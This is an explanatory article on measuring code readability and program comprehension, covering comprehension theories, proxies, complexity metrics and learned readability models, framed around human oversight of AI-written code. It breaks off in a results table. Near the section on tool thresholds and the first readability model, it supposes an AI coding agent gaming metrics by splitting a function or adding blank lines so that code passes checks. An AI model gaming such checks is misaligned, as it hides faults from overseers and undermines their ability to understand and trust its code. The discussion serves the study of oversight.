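# Measuring code readability and human understanding of programs

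## What does it mean to understand a program?

Program comprehension is the process by which a person works out what source code does and how. It takes up between 58% and 70% of developers' time, according to estimates cited in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for a way to measure how hard a program is to understand. They have counted branches and symbols in the code, trained statistical models on people's ratings, tested readers with questions, and recorded readers' eye movements and brain activity. This work has produced no standard measure, and the existing measures agree only weakly with one another.

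For most of that time the practical interest lay in maintenance, since code that nobody understands is expensive to repair. People now have another reason to care, because AI systems write much of the code that defines, trains and evaluates AI models (research code, for short), and somebody has to decide whether to run it, trust it or build on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that as of May 2026 the AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers at the company running coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set the priorities and judge the results.

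People cannot read all of this line by line, and some teams have stopped trying. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and also reviews it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how this works. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the work that led to it. More agents then look for bugs and security flaws, and a classifier decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the change's author. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%.

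That is a good record, but Wang says code review serves both to catch faults before they ship and to spread an understanding of the codebase across the team, and the rate of undone changes reflects only the first. Anthropic similarly defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build upon. The company has figures on whether code works, such as a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, as graded by a Claude model. On whether code is understandable, it has the impressions of its staff, many of whom think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Whether a measurement could replace those impressions depends first on what one wants to measure.

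### Readability, legibility, complexity and understandability

Researchers use these words loosely. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) collected definitions from earlier papers and found that they defined the same word differently and used different words for the same thing. Distinguishing four properties avoids most of the confusion.

Legibility is how easily a reader can pick out the elements of a program on the screen. It depends on visual features such as spacing, indentation, line breaks and capital letters. Readability is people's judgment of how easy a piece of code looks to read. The most influential definition, from Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer, is "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand", and researchers usually obtain it by asking for a rating from one to five. Oliveira and colleagues instead use "readability" for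 the features that help a reader, such as familiar constructs and meaningful names. Complexity is a property of the code's text or structure alone, and a complexity metric is a number that a program can compute from it, such as a count of branches. Understandability, which some papers call comprehensibility, is how easily a given reader can form a correct idea of what the code does. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, distinguish readability, which mostly concerns how easily a person can process the code's textual form, from comprehensibility, which also includes reasoning about its meaning.

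Code can do well on one of the four and badly on another. A function that uses twelve branches to turn the numbers 1 to 12 into month names scores badly on a branch count, but any programmer can follow it at a glance. A neatly indented routine with variables named `a1` to `a9` is legible but tiresome to read.

The case that matters most for oversight is code that is easy to read but that the reader still doesn't understand. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, by Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, gives an example in four lines of Java. The code creates a client for sending web requests, asks an object named `CookieManager` for the cookies that belong to a web address, writes those cookies to a log, and attaches them to the client's future requests. The lines are short, the names are sensible, and the code has no branches. Scalabrino and colleagues argue that any developer and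 every readability metric in the literature would rate the snippet readable. But a reader who has never used the library cannot tell, however carefully they read, whether the call `getCookie(url)` might fail with an error, return nothing, or change something elsewhere in the program, because the four lines don't contain that information.

Research code is full of calls to functions whose behavior isn't visible where they are called. Suppose a training script converts a network's raw scores into probabilities, then passes them to the cross-entropy function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The script reads smoothly and runs without an error. But the function already converts raw scores into probabilities, and only a reader who knows this will notice that the script applies the conversion twice and trains the model on the wrong loss.

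### How a reader builds a mental model

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. The term "mental model" comes from psychology and means an internal representation of some material that is coherent enough for a person to recall the material, reason about it or change it. Most researchers think that understanding a program consists of building such a model, but they have disagreed about how readers build one.

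Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer, in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (1979), described understanding a program as a bottom-up process. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, so a reader groups lines into chunks and remembers what each chunk does. For example, three lines might copy `a` into a temporary variable, `b` into `a`, and the temporary variable into `b`. An experienced programmer stores them as one item, "swap a and b". Combined with the comparison just above, the swap becomes "put these two in order", and with the loops around it, "sort the list". By then the reader remembers what the code does but not its exact wording. Shneiderman's memory experiments supported this idea. When he asked people to memorise a working program and a shuffled one, experienced programmers recalled far more of the working program, while beginners did about equally badly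 on both. The experts did better on the working program because they could group its lines into chunks they already knew, which they couldn't do with the shuffled lines.

In *Towards a Theory of the Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1983), Ruven Brooks proposed that programmers understand code from the top down. They guess what a program does almost at once, often from its name alone, and split that guess into smaller ones. A payroll program, for example, must read employee records somewhere and calculate tax somewhere else. They then scan the code for evidence. Brooks called the fragments that confirm a guess "beacons", and his standard example was a swap of two values inside a pair of loops, which signals a sort. A reader who spots the swap doesn't need to trace the loops, so experts can read quickly. But a hurried expert will also confidently mistake code for a sort if it contains the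 same beacon and does something slightly different.

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich proposed that experienced programmers use two kinds of knowledge to read code. They know "plans", which are stereotyped fragments such as a loop that keeps a running total, and they know unwritten conventions, such as that a variable's name should match its job. To test this, Soloway and Ehrlich asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in a missing line in short programs. Some of the programs followed the conventions, while others worked just as well but broke one, for example by using a variable named `max` to hold the smallest value. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on the conventional programs but lost most of that lead on the unconventional ones.

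In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1987), Nancy Pennington examined what a reader's finished mental model of a program contains. She had 80 professional programmers study short pieces of code and answer questions about them. They understood the order in which operations run sooner than they understood what the code was for. She concluded that readers first model the program's steps and only later what those steps accomplish in the world outside it. When a group of the programmers went on to modify a program of about 200 lines, their knowledge of its purpose caught up. A person can therefore follow every step of a program without yet knowing its purpose, and what they learn depends partly on what they have to do with the code.

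In most later accounts, readers can switch between the two directions, working from the top where the code looks familiar and from the bottom where it does not. The top-down route is awkward for someone overseeing code that an AI system wrote, because it relies on guesses about what the code does. A programmer who wrote the code, or sat next to the person who did, starts with good guesses, but an overseer who sees only the finished change has just its title and description to guess from, and the same AI system probably wrote those too.

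### A property of the reader and the text together

Chunks, beacons and plans are all in the reader's memory, so on any of these theories the same code can be easy for one person and hard for another. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of mobile app code that an Android developer would follow easily but an ordinary Java developer might not. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* that understandability depends on both the reader and the code, and that it cannot be assumed to be computable from the code alone. They count language models as readers, so experiments are needed to test whether people can also follow the code that a model can.

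If this is right, the claim that code is understandable is incomplete unless it specifies a reader and, given Pennington's work, probably a task. Someone deciding whether a training run may start has to know what the code will do to the data and the model. Someone extending the code also has to know how its parts fit together.

It also limits what we can conclude from existing experiments. Arvan and colleagues note that about 90% of the comprehension studies published between 2010 and 2019 included students as participants, although the results were meant to apply to professional engineers, who read code differently. The people who oversee research code at an AI laboratory are an even narrower group.

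### Proxies, validity and reliability

Researchers cannot observe a mental model, so they observe something else as a stand-in for understanding, called a comprehension proxy. Arvan and colleagues divide a proxy into a task and a measure, such as predicting a program's output and the time this takes. Neither part means much without the other. For example, a researcher learns nothing from perfect accuracy on trivial questions.

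The choice of proxy can decide the result. Take the data of Scalabrino and colleagues, who showed Java methods to 63 students and professionals in a study of 121 metrics, asked them whether they understood each method, and put three questions to those who said yes. The answer to the opening question is perceived understanding. The share of the three questions that a reader gets right is actual understanding:

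AU = (number of correct answers) / (number of questions)

Sorting methods into "understood" and "not understood" also requires a threshold. De Silva and colleagues reused 440 of these evaluations and found that readers claimed to understand the method in 304 cases (69%), answered at least two questions correctly in 215 (49%), and answered all three correctly in 77 (17.5%). The share of methods counted as understood therefore depended heavily on the proxy, even though the readers and the code were the same. In 227 of the 304 cases where readers claimed to understand, they got at least one question wrong. Reporting that one understands code and then failing questions about it is called false understanding, and it is the error an overseer has most reason to fear.

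A proxy has validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. It has reliability if it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement or when another rater makes it. The number of characters in a file is perfectly reliable, since every count comes out the same, and as a measure of understanding it has little validity. The reverse combination is not available, because noise puts a ceiling on validity. In classical test theory, if two repeated measurements with a proxy correlate at 0.49, the proxy cannot correlate with anything else at more than the square root of that, 0.7. (Despite its title, the study by Arvan and colleagues is about validity in this sense, since it asks how closely proxies track an outside standard.)

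Validity is harder to establish because it requires a standard to compare the proxy with. Arvan and colleagues reject the idea of testing students and professionals and checking that their scores match, because two groups can agree on a proxy that has nothing to do with comprehension. Instead, they had five senior engineers rank eight snippets by difficulty over three rounds of anonymous feedback, and took the resulting consensus as the standard. They asked for a ranking because people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one thing on a scale. This is a sensible solution, but the standard is still expert opinion from a small panel on a small set of code.

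### The statistics

A branch count and a reading time have different units, so researchers usually check only whether the two put snippets in the same order. Two measures of rank correlation quantify this agreement, and both range from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), with 0 meaning no relation. Suppose a metric ranks five snippets, from easiest to hardest, as A, B, C, D, E, while readers' times rank them B, A, C, E, D.

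- Kendall's tau takes every pair of snippets and subtracts the share of pairs on which the two orders disagree from the share on which they agree. Here they agree on eight of the ten pairs, so tau = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
- Spearman's rho works from the distance d between each snippet's two ranks, by the formula rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Four snippets are one place apart and one is in the same place, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

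Tau and rho can differ on the same data, which matters when comparing a paper that reports one with a paper that reports the other. The expected sign also depends on how understanding is measured, since a good complexity metric should correlate positively with reading time and negatively with correct answers.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters. It equals 1 − observed/expected, where observed is the raters' actual disagreement and expected is the disagreement if the same ratings were assigned at random. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By Krippendorff's convention, data with an alpha below 0.667 are too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. Suppose two raters sort ten snippets into readable and unreadable, and agree on eight. If they agree on four readable snippets and four unreadable ones, alpha is 0.62. If all eight are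 readable, alpha drops to about −0.06, because two people who find almost everything readable would agree that often by chance. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two raters. When pairs of researchers on Oliveira and colleagues' team independently judged which of 523 papers belonged in their review of readability research, their kappa was 0.323, which counts as only fair agreement.

AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a classifier ranks snippets when it gives each one a score, such as an estimated chance that a reader will understand it. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen snippet that readers understood scores higher than a randomly chosen one that they did not, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three understood snippets score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two others score 0.6 and 0.2, the classifier orders five of the six possible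 pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. A useless classifier can still have high accuracy. Readers answered all three questions correctly in only 17.5% of the evaluations that De Silva and colleagues reused, so a classifier that ignores the code and always predicts failure is right 82.5% of the time, even though its AUC is 0.5.

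## What do complexity metrics count?

Some complexity metrics count lines, some count branches or symbols, and the newest gives extra weight to nested branches. Each metric gives the same result every time it is run on the same code, so the open questions are all about validity, or whether the metrics measure what they are meant to measure.

A short function of a kind common in training code shows how the metrics differ. Each training step changes a neural network's weights, and the function returns a number to multiply that change by. During the first `warmup` steps, the multiplier rises from 0 towards 1. After that, it stays at 1 unless the size of the change, `norm`, exceeds `limit`, in which case the multiplier reduces the size to exactly `limit`.

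```python
def scale(step, warmup, norm, limit):
    if step < warmup:
        return step / warmup
    else:
        if norm > limit:
            return limit / norm
        else:
            return 1
```

A programmer could also return each answer as soon as it is known, which makes both `else` lines unnecessary:

```python
def scale(step, warmup, norm, limit):
    if step < warmup:
        return step / warmup
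    if norm > limit:
        return limit / norm
    return 1
```

The two versions behave identically.

### Lines and branches

The simplest metric is lines of code, which usually excludes blank lines and comments. The nested version has eight lines and the early-return version has six. By the mid-1970s some companies limited the length of their modules, IBM to 50 lines and TRW to two pages. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) objected that a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements could have 33.5 million paths (2 to the power 25), and that nobody would test more than a few of them. He wanted a number that would identify modules that are hard to test or maintain.

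McCabe represented a program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible move from one block to another. With e edges, n nodes and p separate routines, cyclomatic complexity is

v = e − n + 2p

The graph of `scale` has six nodes: two tests, three return statements and a common exit. Two edges leave each test and one leaves each return statement, which makes seven. So v = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3, and both versions score 3 because they have the same graph. This number is the size of the smallest set of paths that can be combined to form all the others. McCabe also showed that v equals the number of conditions plus one, so one can calculate it without drawing the graph.

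McCabe's measure has a clear meaning as a guide to testing, but he had less evidence that it also reflects how hard code is to maintain. He examined 24 Fortran subroutines from a graphics system, which the project members told him they had picked because they were troublesome. Ten of them scored between 16 and 64, and the members' ranking of the subroutines by reliability closely matched his ranking by complexity. He recommended an upper limit of 10, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", but made an exception for long lists of independent cases, such as a function that turns numbers into month names.

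In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988), Martin Shepperd pointed out how much cyclomatic complexity leaves out. A sequence of statements without a branch scores 1 regardless of its length. An `else` adds nothing, and a condition adds 1 whether or not it is nested inside others. Shepperd conceded that leaving out `else` may do no harm when estimating testing effort, but considered it a serious defect in a measure of comprehension.

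### Symbols

Maurice Halstead, in *Elements of Software Science* (1977), counted symbols instead. He divided them into operators, which do something, and operands, which have something done to them. Let N₁ and N₂ be the total numbers of operators and operands, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of distinct ones. Then:

- length N = N₁ + N₂
- vocabulary n = n₁ + n₂
- volume V = N × log₂ n
- difficulty D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)
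- effort E = D × V

Volume comes from information theory. Picking one symbol from a vocabulary of n takes log₂ n bits, so a program of N symbols has a volume of N log₂ n bits. *A Simpler Model of Software Readability* (Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu, 2011) suggests imagining a reader who stops at each symbol to look it up in a mental table. Difficulty goes up when code uses more kinds of operator or repeats the same operands more often. Halstead meant effort to indicate the mental work of writing or maintaining the program.

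If we count `if`, `else`, `return` and the comparison and division signs as operators, and the variables and the number 1 as operands, the nested version of the body of `scale` has 11 operators of 6 kinds and 9 operands of 5 kinds, so V = 20 × log₂ 11 ≈ 69.2. The early-return version has 9 operators of 5 kinds and the same operands, so V = 18 × log₂ 10 ≈ 59.8. Deleting `else` twice therefore lowers effort, the metric's estimate of mental work, by 28%, from about 374 to 269.

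That result depends on the counting rule, which varies between tools. IBM's *Halstead effort* documentation for a product that analyses COBOL and PL/I programs defines the distinct operators as the distinct types of statement. If only the comparison and division signs counted as operators in `scale`, both versions would have a volume of exactly 39.

Shen, Conte and Dunsmore, Halstead's colleagues at Purdue University, were early critics. In *Software Science Revisited* (1981), they found that some of his equations had no theoretical foundation and that the supporting data analysis was weak. The formulas also derive several measures from one underlying quantity. In the 100 short snippets that Posnett and colleagues analysed, the rank correlation between volume and the number of symbols was 0.99.

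### The Maintainability Index

In the early 1990s Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister combined these counts into a single score. Arie van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, recounts how they did it. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard rated the maintainability of several C and Pascal systems from 1 to 100, and the researchers computed 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. The version in wide use today is

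MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 v − 16.2 ln LOC

where V is Halstead's volume, v is cyclomatic complexity and LOC is lines of code. Microsoft's programming environment Visual Studio rescales the result to run from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. On that scale the nested version of `scale` gets 67 and the early-return version 70.

Van Deursen objects that nobody has explained the index's coefficients and that toolmakers copied them without refitting them to newer languages. The original data covered only a few small systems. The index also uses averages, which can hide the code that most needs attention. For example, a file with 99 trivial functions and one function of complexity 200 has an average complexity of about 3.

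### Nesting

SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, designed Cognitive Complexity to measure understandability directly. Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*, abandons graphs and information theory for rules based on programmers' intuitions:

- Add 1 for each structure that interrupts the top-to-bottom flow, such as an `if`, a loop or a block that catches errors. A switch statement adds 1 in total, however many cases it has.
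- Add a further 1 to such a structure for each level at which it sits inside another.
- Add 1 for each `else` or `else if`, with no penalty for nesting, because the reader has already paid the mental cost at the `if`.
- Add 1 for each run of identical logical operators, so that `a and b and c` costs the same as `a and b`, and 1 for each function that calls itself.
- Add nothing for an early return or for the function itself.

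In the nested version of `scale`, the outer `if` adds 1, its `else` adds 1, the inner `if` adds 2 because it is nested one level deep, and the last `else` adds 1, for a total of 5. The early-return version has two `if` statements at the top level and scores 2. The month-name function, whose cyclomatic complexity is 12, scores 1 when written as a switch statement and 12 when written as a chain of `else if` branches.

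These scores look more sensible than McCabe's, but only because the rules encode what experienced programmers already believe. Shepperd argued in 1988 that nobody needs a metric if intuition about complexity is reliable, and that intuition can't validate a metric if it isn't. A defender could reply that a formula that reproduces expert intuition would still save work, because no team can ask an expert about every function, but the formula would then need to be tested against how well readers understand code. SonarSource measured acceptance by whether developers in 22 open-source projects fixed the code that the metric flagged, and found that about 77% of them accepted it. Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the "Cognitive Complexity" Measure*, compared the metric with data from experiments on readers and found that it did about as well as the older metrics.

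### Names and meaning

Now make two separate changes to the early-return version. First, replace the names `step`, `warmup`, `norm` and `limit` with `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, so that the second test becomes:

```python
    if c > d:
        return d / c
```

Second, keep the original names but turn the division upside down:

```python
    if norm > limit:
        return norm / limit
```

The second change introduces a bug. Suppose the limit is 1 and a weight update has size 10. The correct function returns a scaling factor of 0.1, which shrinks the update to 1. The faulty function returns 10, which enlarges the update to 100. The further an update exceeds the limit, the more the faulty function magnifies it.

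| Version | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity | Halstead volume | Maintainability Index (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 8 | 3 | 5 | 69.2 | 67 |
| Early returns | 6 | 3 | 2 | 59.8 | 70 |
| Early returns, names replaced by letters | 6 | 3 | 2 | 59.8 | 70 |
| Early returns, division reversed | 6 | 3 | 2 | 59.8 | 70 |

Neither change affects any of the scores, and the same is true in the nested version. Halstead's formulas depend on the number of distinct operands but not on their names, and the other counts don't involve operands.

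None of these metrics is meant to find bugs, but an overseer has to understand the code in order to notice mistakes like the upside-down division, and the names make that possible. Someone who reads `norm > limit` followed by `norm / limit` can see that the function will enlarge something already too large. If the code instead says `c > d` followed by `c / d`, a reader can trace every step correctly and still have no reason to object. The metrics would rate both versions as equally hard to understand.

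### The overlap with length

Long functions take longer to read, and they tend to contain more branches and symbols. Any count that rises with length will therefore correlate with reading time, even if branches themselves don't slow readers down. To show that branches affect reading time, a researcher has to compare functions of similar length or control for length statistically.

This problem is more serious the more closely the counts follow length. Most studies measure this with Pearson's correlation, which indicates how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. If R² between branches and lines is close to 1, counting branches adds almost no information to a line count.

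Shepperd reviewed the early studies and concluded that for much software cyclomatic complexity was "no more than a proxy for" lines of code, and often a worse predictor. He suggested that the number of branches should follow length closely in an operating system, which is full of decisions, and much less closely in code that mostly calculates. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found about one decision for every four executable lines in a long-established software library, with an R² of 0.925, and compared the two metrics to noisy temperature readings in Fahrenheit and Centigrade. The R² probably overstates the fit, because the analysis forced the fitted line through zero, which usually raises R².

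The best defence of the metric is *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (2015), by Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues. They collected 33 earlier papers, most of which reported an R² above 0.5 and several above 0.9, and then measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. They found only a moderate linear correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. For the C functions R² was 0.43, after a *Corrigendum* (2017) lowered it by 0.01. The correlation was moderate mainly because the number of branches varies more among longer functions.

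Landman and colleagues traced many of the higher figures to adding up scores over whole files. Every function adds at least 1 to the total complexity and at least a line or so to the total length, so both totals grow with the number of functions in the file, whatever the functions contain. One 1984 study found no correlation across 517 pieces of Fortran. It then sorted the pieces into five groups by size and reported an R² of 0.94 from the average complexity of each group. Totals for classes, which are bundles of related functions, raise a similar problem. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) examined 862,517 Java classes and found a correlation of 0.79 between cyclomatic complexity and a metric based on how many functions a class can trigger.

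In *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, argues that the relation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code (LOC) is a curve, though most researchers look for a straight line. In 730,000 Java methods, he found that complexity grows roughly as 0.45 × LOC^0.71. He then rewrote the Maintainability Index using only lines of code, and the result was within 10% of the original for 99.7% of the methods. If his formula also fits the code that Visual Studio checks, a typical function can reach about 180 lines before Visual Studio stops rating it highly maintainable.

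This damages the index more than it damages cyclomatic complexity, which contributes so little to the index that replacing it hardly matters. Landman and colleagues' result still holds for individual functions, where a linear fit on length leaves more than half of the variation in branch count unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation reflects the curve Jones describes, and some is real information about how the code branches. That information may not be related to how hard people find the code, so a metric should have to predict difficulty better than a line count does before anyone relies on it.

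### Thresholds in code-checking tools

Programmers mostly encounter these metrics as warnings. The *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* check in clang-tidy, for C and C++, flags any function with a Cognitive Complexity above 25 by default. Biome's *noExcessiveCognitiveComplexity* rule, for JavaScript, has a default limit of 15, so a function that scores 20 gets a warning from Biome but not from clang-tidy. SonarSource's SonarQube can include the metric in a "quality gate", a set of conditions that new code must meet.

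Visual Studio treats a Maintainability Index of 20 or more as high and anything below 10 as low. Van Deursen could find no justification for these limits, but a reader of his post supplied Microsoft's explanation that it wanted to reduce noise by flagging only really suspicious code. That is a reasonable way to limit warnings, but a passing score is weak evidence that anyone understands the code. Toolmakers disagree about which metrics to include. SciTools still offers the full set of Halstead metrics, while Teamscale deliberately omits the Maintainability Index and combines manual reviews with simpler indicators such as function length, nesting depth and duplicated code.

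All of these checks work unmodified on AI-written code because they need only the text, and they are easy to automate from end to end. Hyrax advertises a tool that monitors cyclomatic complexity on every change and, when a function crosses the threshold, proposes a rewrite that lowers the score while preserving behaviour. Campbell foresaw that people would work to improve whatever SonarSource measured, and wrote in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* that the company had therefore tried to make the metric reward good habits.

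An AI coding agent can work towards a score much faster than a person can, and it has easy ways to do so. Suppose a team set the limit for Cognitive Complexity at 4. The nested version of `scale` would fail with a score of 5. An agent could move the inner `if` and `else` into a second function and call it from the first. Each function would then score 2 and pass. Total cyclomatic complexity would rise from 3 to 4, because McCabe's formula adds 1 for every extra routine, but a check on individual functions would not detect the increase. To find out what happens to an oversized change, an overseer would now have to find and read the second function, which would pass the check even if its division were upside down.

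## How do models learned from people's ratings score readability?

A complexity metric applies a rule that its designers chose, whereas a readability model is learned from people's ratings of pieces of code. A statistical procedure looks for the combination of features that best predicts those ratings. (The Maintainability Index came about in a similar way, but from ratings of a few whole systems.) The model can then score code that nobody has rated. At best, it predicts how the people who supplied the ratings would rate that code, and people can rate code highly without understanding it.

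### The first model

Buse and Weimer, in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, introduced the approach and proceeded as follows:

1. They took 100 snippets from five open-source Java projects. Each snippet had three consecutive simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, plus any comments, blank lines and loop or `if` headers around them, which made 4 to 11 lines. They kept the snippets short on purpose, to remove context and isolate surface features.
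2. They asked 120 computer science students at the University of Virginia to rate every snippet from 1 to 5. They told the students only that readability is a judgment of how easy code is to understand.
3. They averaged the 120 ratings of each snippet. The averages formed two clusters, so they split them at 3.14 and called the lower group "less readable" and the upper group "more readable".
4. They computed 25 features of each snippet, all of them averages or maximums, such as the average line length and the largest number of identifiers (names of variables, functions and so on) in any line.
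5. They trained classifiers to predict a snippet's group from its features, each time using nine tenths of the snippets for training and the rest for testing.

The best classifiers put 75% to 80% of the snippets in the right group. One of them also estimated the probability that a snippet was "more readable", and these probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the average ratings. Individual students' ratings correlated with the average at only 0.55, so Buse and Weimer called the model "just as good" as a human. That comparison favours the model, because they trained it to predict the average, while each student gave a personal opinion. Still, the students evidently shared some preferences, and simple features captured many of them.

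Many identifiers per line and long lines were the strongest predictors of low ratings from the students, while blank lines predicted high ratings. Branches and loops mattered little. The average length of names didn't matter at all, though a very long name predicted a lower rating. Replacing the names in `scale` with single letters would shorten its lines, so this model would probably rate the function as more readable. Buse and Weimer warned against using the model as a guide to writing code, since nobody would benefit from five blank lines after every line. An AI coding agent told to raise the score might add those blank lines.

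Buse and Weimer also ran the model on 15 Java programs with over two million lines in total. Functions with low scores were more likely to trigger warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for probable bugs. They were also more likely to change in the next release and to contain a line whose last edit was a bug fix. But Buse and Weimer counted a whole function as faulty if it had a single warning or repaired line. Long functions have more lines that can go wrong, and the study did not compare functions of equal length. Buse and Weimer had meant the model's features to be independent of length, but the features turned out to depend on it.

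### Three features instead of 25

Posnett and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings. A common rule of thumb is to have 10 to 20 data points per feature, so 100 snippets can support perhaps five to ten features. A model with 25 features can fit chance patterns in the sample. They also found that several features depended on snippet size. One of these, the number of times the most frequent character occurs, had a correlation of 0.84 with the total number of characters.

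Their own model has three features: Halstead's volume V, the number of lines, and entropy. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the snippet's bytes (roughly, its characters) that each distinct byte accounts for, so it is higher when the characters are more varied. (Some later descriptions wrongly give it as the entropy of tokens, meaning whole words and symbols.) The probability that a snippet is "readable" is

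P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 8.87 − 0.033 V + 0.40 Lines − 1.5 Entropy

For an 8-line snippet with a volume of 200 and an entropy of 4.2, z = 8.87 − 6.6 + 3.2 − 6.3 = −0.83, which gives a probability of about 0.30. Spreading the same symbols over 12 lines raises z to 0.77 and the probability to about 0.68, so the same program is now classified as readable instead of unreadable. This calculation holds entropy fixed, although the extra line breaks and indentation would change it slightly.

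Adding lines raises the score only because the volume stays the same, which makes the code less dense. The formula also ranks the two versions of `scale` in the opposite order to Cognitive Complexity. The nested version has two more lines, which add 0.80 to z, and 9.4 more units of volume, which subtract 0.31. With entropy again held fixed, the two unnecessary `else` lines raise the score.

### Layout, vocabulary and neural networks

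Dorn, in *A General Software Readability Model*, added features that measure how code looks on a screen, treating a snippet partly as an image. Dorn's program lists the indentation of each line and applies a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of numbers into slow and fast waves. A few waves are enough to describe a run of similarly shaped blocks, while ragged code takes many. Other features measure how much area each syntax-highlighting colour covers, whether signs such as `=` line up in columns, and how many names contain English words.

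Dorn also collected much more data. The 360 snippets were about 10, 30 or 50 lines long and came from Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Dorn recruited 5,468 people through an online course and a programming forum, and each rated up to 20 snippets. The resulting model used seven features and had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average ratings, compared with 0.31 for Buse and Weimer's published model. Most of that gap came from the new data. When Dorn trained a model using the older features on the new ratings, Dorn's features beat them by only 5% overall, though by 16% to 26% within a single language.

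Dorn also repeated the FindBugs test and reported that methods (Java's word for functions) with low scores were 2.24 times as likely to have a warning as those with high scores. This figure is the average of the ratios in ten projects, and in two of them the high-scoring methods were more likely to have a warning. On average, FindBugs flagged 13.1% of the low-scoring methods and 8.5% of the high-scoring ones. These percentages are again not adjusted for length.

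Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, added features based on vocabulary. They measured how many words a method's comments share with its names, how many words in the names appear in a dictionary, how specific those words are, and how easy the comments are to read as English. They also invited 30 students to rate 200 complete Java methods of 10 to 50 lines, and nine finished. They then retrained each set of features on each collection of ratings and measured how many snippets it classified correctly:

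| Features | Buse and Weimer's snippets | Dorn's snippets | Whole Java methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer | 81.0% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Posnett and colleagues | 78.0% | 72.8% | 66.0% |
| Dorn | 81.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Vocabulary only | 74.0% | 78.1% | 76.5% |
| All combined | 87.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |

On whole methods, the vocabulary features alone did slightly better than any of the older feature sets, and the combined set did best everywhere. Its lead was statistically significant only when Scalabrino and colleagues pooled the three collections. The figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned one of the vocabulary features on the same ratings. The feature that checks words against a dictionary also doesn't measure whether a name suits the code, so renaming `limit` to `banana` would not lower the score on that feature.

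Neural networks don't need anyone to choose features. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Mi, Hao, Ou and Ma published in 2022. The network processes a snippet as an image, a grid of characters and a series of words, and it reached 85.3% accuracy on the three collections combined. According to *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), models based on CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, have since outperformed earlier approaches.

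### Whole functions and classes

Those accuracies come from testing a model on snippets from the same collections as its training data, but an overseer would want to score whole functions and files.

Posnett and colleagues tried this on Lucene, a search library. The older model rated every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. Their own formula rated some long functions as readable and others as unreadable, but it gave nearly all of them scores at one extreme or the other. For example, a 100-line function with an entropy of 4.2 would have about a 99% probability of being readable if its volume were 1,140, but about 1% if its volume were 1,440, because the terms for lines and volume are both far larger than any in the training data. Nobody had rated functions of that length, so Posnett and colleagues couldn't check which scores were right.

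More ratings have since become available. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, compared the models, some of which they had to rebuild, on several collections. Two of these were new to all the older models: 304 whole Java classes, and 119 snippets from the software company JetBrains. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and people's ratings:

| Model | Buse and Weimer's snippets | Dorn's snippets | Whole Java methods | Whole Java classes | JetBrains snippets |
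|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of statements | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.36 | −0.57 | −0.28 |
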